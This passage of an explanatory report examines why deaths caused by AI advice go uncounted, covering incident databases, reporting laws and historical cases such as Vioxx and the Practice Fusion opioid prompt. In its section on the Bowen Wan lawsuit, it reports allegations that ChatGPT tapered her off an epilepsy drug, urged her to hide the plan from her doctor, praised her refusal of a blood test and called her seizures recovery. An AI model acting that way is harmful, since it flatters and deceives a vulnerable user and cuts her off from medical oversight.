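| Conversations in which Americans sought support (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Individuals harmed in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 4 |

The estimates suggest that the typical conversation had become much safer while the total number of bad responses grew, but someone who looked only at the databases would conclude that chatbots had become several times more dangerous in a year. Most bad responses lead to no injury, so we wouldn't expect the databases to contain millions of entries. But only six of the 12 entries for 2025 described individual cases, and the others were safety tests or general stories about the problem.

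The estimates are rough. OpenAI measured its models on challenging conversations, so bad responses were probably rarer in ordinary ones, and the calculation assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty, harm per conversation fell while use grew in 58.6% of runs, both rose in 9.8%, and the rest were inconclusive. They could make these estimates only because a company had chosen to publish usage data.

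Mengesha and colleagues decline to judge when experts can't agree, or when the highest plausible estimate of harm or exposure is more than 100 times the lowest. They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and they probably couldn't classify deaths from medical advice either. Chat logs might provide data on exposure, but no source provides the number of deaths, and the net number could be negative if chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause.

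The method can't produce a negative result, because it treats every quantity as positive. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents, but nobody keeps a database of, for example, heart attacks that a chatbot caught in time. The method also won't discover new ways in which AI does harm, as they acknowledge, because an analyst has to think of a harm before counting it.

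### What a news database misses

For self-driving cars, researchers can check a news database against a far more complete record. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year, and it penalizes those that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database over the 85 months ending in February 2025.

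The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 reports. The two series were barely correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. News is often late, so the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction but found no significant match.

They then used the same rules to sort each month of both series into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.062. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although companies had reported at least one collision every month.

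The test is a somewhat unfair measure of the database. Many of the collisions were presumably minor, so news outlets were unlikely to report them. Six phases are also hard to detect in a series that is mostly zeros. When Abraham and colleagues read the entries themselves and used their knowledge of the industry, they could identify when Waymo and Cruise had put their cars on California's roads and when Cruise had withdrawn them.

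But that reading worked because a few well-known companies ran the cars and everyone could see where. A collision is also one of the easiest AI failures to notice, since it leaves a damaged car with a known owner, and often a witness. If the news covers collisions this badly, it will not report strokes among people who asked a chatbot about their pills.

Companies subject to mandatory reporting also had to report their mileage, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate incidents per million miles. This rate seemed to fall while the number of incidents stayed flat. The fall was not statistically significant, but nobody could have looked for it without the mileage.

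### Medical device reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, and manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reviews the results for AI. Of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, 16% described actual harm, 9% disruption to care and 4% near misses. In a separate study, companies had recalled 43 of 903 authorized AI devices, or 4.8%.

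Neither figure is a rate of harm, because the reports don't show how many patients a device handled without trouble. They also rarely distinguish problems caused by the AI from those caused by the scanner, the data connection or the user. In one analysis, developers had updated 44.9% of authorized radiology devices after approval, and the available records only partly connect the updated versions to later problems.

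An AI's mistake can also enter the medical record as the doctor's own. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an experiment with 457 clinicians in which a deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an explanation of the AI's reasoning did not significantly protect them. In a real hospital, the chart would record the wrong diagnosis as the doctor's, and any inquiry would probably start with the doctor.

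Device reporting suits an infusion pump that stops, because somebody sees it stop. In *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) use "silent failure" to describe a system that keeps running normally while it becomes less useful, as patients, data or hospital routines change. Such a system doesn't fail on a particular day, so there is no event to report. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that one prediction model the Veterans Health Administration used nationwide gave more false alarms over time.

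Hospitals can detect a decline in an AI tool's performance only if they measure it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a national sample, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after installing them in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for deterioration. Another survey in the same review found that 47.4% of hospitals did not check accuracy after deployment. Accuracy is also only a proxy for survival. A hospital can confirm that its sepsis score still matches its sepsis diagnoses without finding out whether more or fewer patients are dying.

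Deliberately reviewing records can reveal errors that nobody would have reported. In a study of 16 Kenyan clinics that Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarize, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these had reached the final notes. They also found 118 visits in which the tool had fully removed an existing risk. Incident reports would probably have identified very few of the 115 harmful cases and none of the 118 beneficial ones.

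### Software that is not a device

The AI systems that most people use are outside the FDA's medical device system. US law defines a medical device by its purpose, so software counts if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. A general-purpose chatbot can therefore reach the public without FDA review, even if many people ask it about chest pain. Mengesha and colleagues noted in May 2026 that the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder, although 35% of Americans aged 18 to 49 were using AI tools for mental health support at least weekly.

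Most insurance software is outside the device rules because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed administrative software from the definition of a device, including software that processes claims or determines eligibility for health benefits. Tools like nH Predict, or the software that contractors use in Medicare's WISeR pilot, would therefore not normally generate device reports. Lenders' credit models are also outside the rules because they have no medical purpose.

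The device system covers a hospital's sepsis alarm, which may affect thousands of patients, better than it covers a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because coverage depends on what a product is for. That criterion is sensible, but it is an odd one to use for counting deaths.

### Legal duties to report AI incidents

Some newer laws require companies to report incidents involving AI, whether or not the product is a medical device. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest. Under the Act, an incident is serious if AI leads directly or indirectly to even one death. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage, credit scoring and the pricing of health and life insurance. On paper, then, a company would have to report the death of a patient whom its triage software had ranked too low.

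However, the duty begins only when the company establishes or suspects a link between its system and the death, and nobody suspects a link when the death is statistical. Timing is another weakness. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most rules on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by more than a year.

Mengesha and colleagues also object that reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities while reports on the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks go to the EU's AI Office, and that nobody has to combine or publish them. The Act requires companies to monitor their products after release, which could in principle reveal slow harm, but it does not specify how they should analyze the data.

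California's SB 53 applies only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. A chatbot that killed 500 people a year in separate incidents would not meet that threshold. The law also covers only certain kinds of event, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, so bad medical advice would not qualify even if it killed more than 50 people in a single incident.

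New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both state laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires public disclosure. As of May 2026, the researchers knew of no other jurisdiction with a mandatory system for reporting AI incidents.

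Lowering the legal reporting threshold to one death would not work well either. Even if the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about their health each week have a risk of dying as low as 0.3% a year, about 17,000 of them die within a week of asking. Almost all would have died anyway. If a company had to report every death that followed a health conversation, regulators would have no way to pick out the few that the conversations had caused. To learn anything from the reports, they would have to do epidemiology, comparing the number of deaths with the number expected among similar people who had not asked.

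### The Bowen Wan lawsuit

Lawsuits have linked particular deaths to chatbot advice when official systems had not. On October 27, 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) summarizes the complaint. Wan, who was 31, took 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, a drug that prevents epileptic seizures. She thought it was affecting her speech and wanted to be more fluent in job interviews after Amazon told her it was eliminating her role.

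The complaint alleges that on January 16 ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, began a plan to cut her dose to zero over about 25 days. It allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan at an appointment on January 29, and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, she had seizures as the dose fell and ChatGPT called her symptoms part of recovery. She died on or about February 12.

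No court has tested these claims. OpenAI described the case as heartbreaking and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13.

The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). People with epilepsy also die this way without having changed their medicine, so the official cause doesn't indicate that a chatbot was involved, and national statistics would count the death as another SUDEP case.

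Her case came to light because her chat logs survived. According to WPXI, citing *The New York Times*, the logs showed that she asked about her concerns with the taper at least 158 times, and that ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them but mostly did not. She was also an unusually heavy user. In 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Without the logs, her parents might have learned that she had stopped taking her pills, but probably not why.

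It also mattered that a laboratory could measure the drug. After her death, her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per milliliter, against a reference range of 3 to 14. The risk was already known, since the FDA's label warns that stopping the drug abruptly can cause more seizures. The label may not help the parents on every point, because it recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks and the alleged plan took about 25 days, although the lawsuit says ChatGPT later sped it up. The case may therefore depend less on the original schedule than on what ChatGPT told her about her seizures and her doctor.

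Her family also looked into her death. Her father, Qun Wan, spoke to her regularly from China, and in early February he was on the phone with her when she suddenly went silent. Her parents found lawyers in another country and filed the case more than eight months after she died. People are also more likely to seek an explanation when someone dies at 31 than at 85.

Other lawsuits rely on similar evidence. Sam Nelson's parents, who allege that ChatGPT's drug advice killed him, filed a 57-page complaint with screenshots of his chats from April 2023 to the morning of his death, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, survived and could give his own account. He says ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him, CBS News reports.

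Suppose an 82-year-old woman asks a chatbot one question about her blood thinner, stops taking it and dies of a stroke six weeks later. Her doctor isn't surprised, nobody tests her blood for the drug, and her daughter doesn't know about the chat. If AI advice does cause deaths on a large scale, most of them probably look more like this one than like Wan's, because far more people ask a single question than send 1,500 messages a week. If the chatbot instead persuades her to keep taking the drug and that prevents the stroke, her daughter has even less reason to look for the chat.

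## How did earlier hidden deaths come to light?

A heart attack in an elderly man with arthritis is not surprising. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, caused many such heart attacks, but for years hardly any doctors reported a connection to the drug. Four other cases involve software, a scoring rule and a slow change in society. In one of them, most of the apparent harm disappeared when investigators looked closely.

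### The first warning about Vioxx

Merck's VIGOR trial, published in 2000 as *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen*, tested whether the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older drug. Researchers randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or a high dose of rofecoxib. Patients on rofecoxib had about half as many ulcers, bleeds and similar events, but 0.4% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

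The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, disclosed in *Expression of Concern* (2005) that the paper had left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. Including them widened the gap to 20 heart attacks against 4. A memo that lawyers later obtained by subpoena showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication.

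VIGOR had no placebo group, so its fivefold gap in heart attacks could mean that rofecoxib caused them or that naproxen prevented them. Merck preferred the second explanation, and regulators in Australia and elsewhere accepted it, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004). The explanation had some basis, because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole gap. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni and colleagues, 2004) later combined the observational studies and found that naproxen prevented about 14%.

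The same researchers combined the randomized trials of rofecoxib in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000 the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, which looks like very few when spread over many trials. Taken together, the trials gave a relative risk of 2.30 with rofecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The risk was similar whether the comparison group took naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo. Jüni and colleagues concluded that rofecoxib should have come off the market years earlier. They had the benefit of hindsight, but anyone with access to the trial results could have done this calculation in 2001.

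### The trial that ended sales

The decisive evidence came from a Merck trial testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, reports on 2,586 patients who took either the standard dose or a placebo. Forty-six patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, against 26 on placebo, for a relative risk of 1.92. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, about three weeks after writing to reassure Australian doctors about its safety.

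The trial was only just large enough to detect a doubled risk. By the method used earlier for deaths, an 80% chance of detecting one requires about 24 events in the placebo group, and this trial had 26. If rofecoxib had raised the risk by only 10%, the same chance of detection would have required about 60 times as many events, and this trial would almost certainly have missed the harm.

In both trials, mortality was similar between the two groups, but the trials were too small to rule out a difference. In VIGOR, rofecoxib patients had about 0.6 more heart attacks per 100 patient-years than naproxen patients, but about 0.8 fewer perforations, blockages and severe bleeds. The drug probably saved some people from a fatal bleed.

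### From heart attacks to a national total

David Graham, an epidemiologist at the FDA, worked with the health care organization Kaiser Permanente to study the drug in ordinary use. Kaiser had computer records of prescriptions, hospital admissions and deaths for more than 6 million Californians. Graham and colleagues found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease among people who had taken painkillers of this general type. They matched each case with up to four similar people who did not have serious heart disease, and compared which drugs the two groups had been taking.

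The results appeared in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005). High-dose rofecoxib multiplied the odds of serious heart disease by 3.58 compared with celecoxib, a rival drug, and the standard dose multiplied them by 1.47. The standard-dose result narrowly missed statistical significance. Although the database was large, only 68 of the patients with heart disease were taking rofecoxib at the time, and only 10 of those were on the high dose.

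The same paper's estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 excess American cases is based on relative risks from the two Merck trials, not on those odds. The relative risk was about 5 for the high dose and 2 for the standard dose. The researchers combined these risks with a normal rate of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year and with 106.7 million prescriptions, 17.6% of them for the high dose. The average patient's added risk was therefore about 1.5 times the normal rate, or 12 to 19 extra cases per 1,000 patient-years. The published range follows if each prescription lasted about 25 days.

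This toll is calculated, and it depends heavily on the relative risks used. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, Graham (2004) told the US Senate that an earlier report on the Kaiser study, using that study's own risks, had arrived at nearly 28,000 cases, a figure he called extremely conservative. The share of cases that were fatal is also uncertain. It was 27% in the Kaiser data, while the paper cites a national figure of 44%. Depending on these choices, the calculated number of deaths ranges from roughly 8,000 to 60,000.

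Graham's account of the dispute inside the FDA is one-sided but specific. He testified that managers pressed him to soften his conclusions, and that one senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor" eight days before Merck withdrew the drug. He also objected to the agency's standard of proof, saying that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not, and that studies large enough to show this were often impossible. After the FDA added heart attack information to the drug's label in 2002, he said, doctors prescribed the high dose as often as before.

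### Could routine records have shown it sooner?

Voluntary reports from doctors and patients did not help reveal rofecoxib's heart attack risk. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions. The first report of a heart attack that named rofecoxib as the suspect arrived at the end of 2003, more than four years after the drug's launch. The total crossed the usual warning threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports. Of these, 93% described heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal, which doctors and patients reported after learning of the risk from the news.

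Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, asked whether a simple count of hospital admissions would have done better. They counted 30,603 heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals between January 1997 and March 2006, regardless of which patients had taken the drug.

Brownstein and colleagues mainly used a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, a kind of control chart that statisticians have also applied to the patients of the British doctor and murderer Harold Shipman. The chart adds up each month's deviation from the expected number. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, but a small, persistent excess accumulates until the total crosses an alarm line. They used 1997 and 1998 as the baseline and set the line so that chance alone would trigger an alarm about once in 50 months.

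The first alarm came in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib went on sale, when heart attack admissions were 9.3% above the expected level. A sustained rise began that November and lasted 48 months, until one month after the drug was withdrawn. While the drug was on sale, the rate of heart attack admissions was 18.5% higher than in the months before and after, or 14% higher after adjustment for season, long-term trend and total admissions.

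The January 2000 alarm would have been easy to dismiss, because with one false alarm every 50 months, the chance of at least one in the first 13 months of monitoring is more than one in five. The sustained rise is much less likely to be due to chance, but rofecoxib can't explain most of it. Even the high estimate of 140,000 excess cases comes to about 26,000 a year. Brownstein and colleagues put American heart attack admissions at almost a million a year, so the drug should have raised them by no more than 2% or 3%. Celecoxib, which went on sale a few months earlier, may have added a little.

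Something else was probably raising the number of heart attack admissions. In 2000, cardiologists adopted a broader definition of heart attack, based on a more sensitive blood test, so hospitals may have diagnosed more of them. The researchers checked that admissions for pneumonia, appendicitis and aneurysm had not followed the same pattern, but a new definition of heart attack would not have affected those. The later fall also matches the drug's withdrawal less closely than it seems to. The hospitals treated 4,569 heart attack patients in 2003 and 3,923 in 2004. The drug was on sale for the first nine months of 2004, and the drop is too large to have happened entirely in the last three, although prescriptions had already been declining.

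So an official could have seen from the admission counts that something had changed in Boston, but not what. Brownstein and colleagues present their method as a way to confirm an existing suspicion, and warn that two hospitals in one city are not enough. That limit is sensible, because an official who had this chart in 2000 but didn't know about VIGOR would have had dozens of possible explanations to check.

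Records that link each patient's prescriptions to later illness are better at revealing hidden harm because they show which drug the patient took. Using such records from four European countries, Patadia and colleagues found that rofecoxib was already strongly linked to heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000, with a relative risk of 4.5 that later settled at around 2. Their method did not correct for confounding, so the early figure may partly reflect which patients got the new drug first.

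Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues repeated the exercise with British family doctors' records in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026), using two methods. The first compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not. Current use of rofecoxib was associated with an 18% higher risk, and the association became statistically significant after three years of sales. The second compared each patient's use just before the event with the same patient's earlier use. It found an 83% higher risk, and the association became significant after two years.

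The second method removes every fixed difference between people, but it can overstate the harm from a new drug. When more and more patients are starting a drug, they are more likely to be taking it in any later period than in an earlier one, whether or not it does harm. The smaller estimate is therefore probably the safer guide. All these researchers knew in advance which drug and which disease to look for. Someone monitoring for unknown harms in 2000 would have had to test thousands of pairs of drugs and diseases and sort out the false alarms.

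### The breast screening failure that shrank

England invites women to breast screening every three years from about age 50 to 70. In May 2018 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that a computer failure had left an estimated 450,000 women without their final invitation since 2009, and that between 135 and 270 of them may have had their lives shortened. He cautioned that the range came from a statistical model, that experts disagreed about the benefits of screening at that age, and that the true number might be considerably lower, according to the text of his statement on the website of Richard Drax, a member of Parliament. News outlets were soon reporting the range as a count of lives lost, according to Cancer Research UK's *Breast screening error women need reassurance not misleading statistics* (2018).

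Hawkes's *Breast cancer screening error* reports a short calculation that the statistician David Spiegelhalter used to check the official estimate. The screening program claims to prevent one early death per 1,400 screens. Dividing 450,000 by 1,400 gives 321 early deaths, or 225 if about 70% of invited women attend. Paul Pharoah, a cancer epidemiologist, thought the official estimate was little more than hand waving, because nobody knows what one extra screen at the end of 20 years of screening achieves. Hawkes adds that as many as 800 women may have avoided unnecessary biopsies and operations because they were not screened.

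The shortfall seems to have gone unnoticed for nine years because it was so thinly spread. About 50,000 missing invitations a year across 79 screening units meant about a dozen fewer women a week at each one. No unit could see the national pattern until a new computer system brought the records together in 2016. In March 2017 one unit noticed that the software used a woman's year of birth but not the month. The contractor replied that the software was working as designed. Public Health England, the agency responsible, found the anomaly again during a data check in December 2017 and declared an incident the next month.

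The estimates then fell quickly. In June, Hunt (2018) told Parliament that up to 174,000 women had been affected and that fewer than 75 may have had their lives shortened. In December, the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) concluded that most of the problem had never existed. The program had always worked by year of birth, so a woman screened in the year she turned 68 had already had her last routine invitation. In 2013, officials wrote in a document that invitations should continue until a woman reached 71. The review's chairs believe that this was a mistake and that nobody noticed the conflict with practice. Five years later, other officials compared practice with the document and thought they had found a computer failure.

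By the end, about 122,000 women had been offered an extra screen. About 5,000 had actually missed an invitation, mainly because staff made errors with clumsy computer systems or units fell behind schedule. Spiegelhalter's arithmetic gives about 60 shortened lives for the 122,000 women and two or three for the 5,000.

No one had observed any of these deaths. The estimate changed because officials had relied on a sentence in a document to judge what should have happened to the women, and had judged wrongly. The false alarm left thousands of women worrying for weeks that they had an undetected cancer, but it also led to better monitoring. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Independent Breast Screening Review recommendations* (2019), officials now check 35 indicators every month, including the ages at which women get their invitations.

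### An opioid prompt for sale

Practice Fusion made medical records software that tens of thousands of American doctors' offices used. In 2016 it took nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer, which news reports identified as Purdue Pharma, and in return added a prompt to the software. The prompt encouraged doctors to assess a patient's pain and then showed treatment options that included extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing staff helped design the prompt, which appeared about 230 million times between July 2016 and the spring of 2019.

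The alert in Practice Fusion's software looked to doctors like any other clinical reminder. Federal prosecutors in Vermont uncovered the kickbacks behind it because they could demand the company's internal documents. In January 2020 Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks and agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases. The settlement also covered claims that the company had dishonestly obtained government certification for its software.

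Prosecutors said that doctors who saw the prompt prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. That comparison may be confounded, since the prompt appeared for particular kinds of patients. The case shows that a company changed medical advice for money on a huge scale, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of any resulting deaths. More than 47,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses in 2017. If the prompt had raised that number by a hypothetical 1%, it would have caused about 470 deaths that year.

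### The liver score and the five-year limit

Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to help decide who is offered a donated liver. It predicts how long a patient would live over the next five years with and without a transplant. The score is the difference, and patients with higher scores get priority.

The complaint about age comes from the five-year limit. In an invented example that follows the logic of the score, the formula predicts that a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old would each live 4.5 of the next five years with a new liver. Without one, the younger patient might last 2.5 years and the older one 1.5, because younger bodies tolerate liver failure better. The younger patient then scores 2 and the older one 3, so the older patient comes first. The formula does not count the decades that the younger patient might live after year five.

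Liver specialists noticed that some of their younger patients kept waiting, and the *Financial Times* publicized the issue widely in 2023. That year, doctors pointed out in *The Lancet* that the formula implausibly predicted longer survival without a transplant for patients with cancer than for patients without it. A 2024 modeling study by Attia and colleagues supported the complaint about age. In this case, the decisive evidence came from outsiders who ran patients through the formula and examined the results.

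The scheme's defenders reply that it gives livers to the patients who stand to gain most over the period doctors can predict. The formula may well reduce total deaths on the waiting list while shifting deaths from older to younger patients.

### A rise in deaths that anyone could have looked up

In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that the death rate among white, non-Hispanic Americans aged 45 to 54 had risen from about 382 per 100,000 in 1999 to 415 in 2013, while rates fell in other rich countries and among Black and Hispanic Americans. Drug and alcohol poisoning, suicide and liver disease accounted for most of the increase. Case and Deaton calculated that 96,000 people would not have died in those years if the rate had stayed at its 1998 level. If it had kept falling at its earlier pace, about half a million would not have died.

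They used government death records that anyone could download for free. Statistical noise was too small to hide the excess deaths. Roughly 100,000 people in this group died each year, so chance would typically move the count by about 300, while the excess in 2013 alone was about 7,000. Researchers had already noticed parts of the pattern, such as rising mortality among the least educated white women and the growing number of overdoses. But the rising rate for whites disappeared when analysts combined all races or all ages, because other groups were doing better.

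Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach soon showed that part of the rise was an artifact of baby boomers moving through the age group, which made the average person in it slightly older in 2013 than in 1999. Adjusted for age, the death rate rose until about 2005 and then leveled off. Rates in other countries had kept falling, so the contrast with them remained. Public data on who was dying and of what were enough to reveal the change but not to explain it. Researchers still argue about the causes, including how much of the rise came from the supply of opioids and how much from lost jobs and weakening communities.

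### How the cases compare

| Case | Estimated harm | Time before it became widely known | Who found it | Evidence that did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | 28,000 to 140,000 excess US cases of serious heart disease | 5 years on sale, 4 of them after the first trial warning | Researchers running a Merck trial | A randomized trial; linked records later confirmed the risk |
| Breast screening | 135–270 shortened lives, soon cut to fewer than 75 | 9 years | Officials at Public Health England | An internal audit, which an outside review largely overturned |
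| Practice Fusion | No reliable estimate | More than 3 years | Federal prosecutors | A criminal inquiry |
| Liver score | No agreed estimate | About 5 years | Liver specialists and journalists | Outside tests of the formula |
| Midlife mortality | 96,000 deaths above the 1998 rate | Up to 15 years | Two economists | A fresh look at public data |

None of these discoveries began with a death certificate. Searching linked records would have revealed rofecoxib's harm early, but the table lists them only as confirmation because nobody had built a system to search them routinely while the drug was on sale.

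The table also has a selection problem, because it can list only cases that somebody found. Rofecoxib at least doubled the risk of a heart attack, Practice Fusion left a paper trail, and the midlife rise was more than 20 times as large as the usual chance variation. A drug that raised heart attacks by 5%, or a badly designed prompt that nobody paid for, would probably be missing from the table. The five cases therefore don't show how often such harms, or similar benefits, go unnoticed.

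The discoveries also took years, even when the signal was strong. When relative risks were much closer to 1, researchers have mostly found the deaths where they already suspected a cause and could measure each person's exposure to it, as with air pollution.

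## How did air pollution research establish deaths that no certificate names?

Hardly any death certificates mention air pollution. One exception is that of Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old Londoner who died after an asthma attack in 2013. Her mother fought for a second inquest, and in 2020 the coroner added air pollution to the causes of death. For nearly everyone else whose death pollution contributed to, the certificate lists heart disease, a stroke or a lung infection, and researchers know about pollution's part only from comparing death rates.

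### The London smog

On December 5, 1952, cold, still air trapped London's coal smoke near the ground, and the smog lasted until December 9. In the week ending December 6, 2,062 people died in Greater London, about the usual number for the time of year. The next week, 4,703 died. Chance typically moves a weekly count of 2,000 deaths by about 45.

Deaths then stayed high for months, at about 50% above the previous year's level in January 1953 and 40% above it in February. The Ministry of Health blamed influenza and attributed no deaths after December 20 to the smog. That cutoff produced the familiar toll of 3,000 to 4,000.

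Fifty years later, researchers checked whether influenza could explain so many deaths. Between December 21 and the end of February, 8,275 more Londoners had died than in the same weeks a year earlier. In a London medical practice of about 6,000 patients, 6% had flu that winter, and over 20 years flu had killed about 0.2% of those who caught it. In a population of 8.6 million, those rates give about 1,030 deaths. To explain the whole excess, flu would have had to infect four times as many people and kill twice as large a share of them. If pollution caused the rest, the total toll comes to roughly 12,000.

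That figure is now common, and *Particulate matter air pollution*, a review of how particles affect the lungs, repeats it. It is less certain than it looks, because the 0.2% fatality rate comes from one practice, and so probably from a handful of deaths, and the baseline is a single earlier winter. The ministry counted 5,655 flu deaths nationwide in the first three months of 1953. Even if all of them had been in London, about 2,600 excess deaths would remain that flu did not explain, bringing the total to around 6,000. The original toll was almost certainly too low, but it is unclear by how much.

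Smaller smogs were much harder to interpret. In a report from the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse* collection, one of the city's medical officers counted about 60 excess deaths during a foggy spell in November, all among people aged 70 or over. The temperature fell to around freezing on the same nights, and the officer could not say how many people had died of cold instead. The officer added that every deadly London smog until then had come with low temperatures.

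### Comparing a city with itself

Separating smoke from cold takes many days of both, including cold days with clean air and mild days with dirty air. A daily time-series study uses thousands of days from the same city. Researchers fit an equation of roughly this form to the daily count of deaths:

**log(expected deaths) = β × pollution + season and long-term trend + weather + day of the week**

The number β is the proportional rise in deaths, on the same day or a day or two later, for each extra unit of pollution. Pollution here usually means particles, measured in micrograms per cubic meter of air. PM10 includes particles up to 10 micrometers across, and PM2.5, or fine particles, includes those up to 2.5 micrometers, which travel deepest into the lungs.

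Comparing a city with itself from day to day rules out most differences between people as an explanation, because its residents' smoking, income and age are nearly the same on Tuesday as on Monday. Only factors that change from day to day along with pollution, mainly weather and epidemics, can bias the result.

In the 1990s, researchers at Johns Hopkins combined data from 90 American cities in the National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study and estimated that deaths rose by 0.41% for each extra 10 micrograms of PM10 per cubic meter of air. In a city with 100 deaths a day, that is 0.4 of a death, while chance alone typically moves the count by 10, so no city's health department could notice the increase in its own figures.

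In 2002 the same researchers discovered that a default setting in their software, S-Plus, had inflated their estimate. The program estimated the pollution effect and the curves for season and weather in turn, adjusting each to fit the others until the results changed by less than a set amount. The default amount suited larger effects. The pollution effect was so small that the program stopped while some of the effect of season and weather was still counted as pollution. With a stricter setting the estimate fell to 0.27%, and with a different way of fitting the curves it fell to 0.21%, about half the original figure.

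Many other teams had used the same software with the same default, so their agreement had been weaker evidence than it seemed. The Health Effects Institute, a research body funded jointly by the US government and the motor industry, arranged for them to redo their work. Most of the links between particles and deaths remained, but many became smaller. Later studies have used even more data. *Particulate matter air pollution* describes one, published in 2019, that covered over 600 cities, mostly in North America, Europe and eastern Asia. The estimated rise in deaths was 0.68% for each extra 10 micrograms of fine particles.

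Time-series studies are good at detecting deaths brought on by a day of bad air, and many of the people who die on such days were already close to death. *Are passive smoking, air pollution and obesity a greater mortality risk*, an article comparing health risks, notes that a British government advisory committee assumed an average loss of two to six months of life after a short pollution episode, and that the loss may often be only a few days.

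Studies that compare daily deaths with daily pollution can't find slow harm. If twenty years of dirty air narrow a man's arteries, his heart attack may come on a clean day. The analysts also remove long-term trends, because so much else changes over the years, and this removes the effect of any damage that builds up gradually.

### Following people for years

Cohort studies look for long-term harm from pollution by following people in cleaner and dirtier places and comparing their death rates. The Harvard Six Cities study, published by Douglas Dockery and colleagues in 1993, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for age, smoking, weight, education and other factors, the death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, the dirtiest city, was 26% higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the cleanest (95% confidence interval 8% to 47%).

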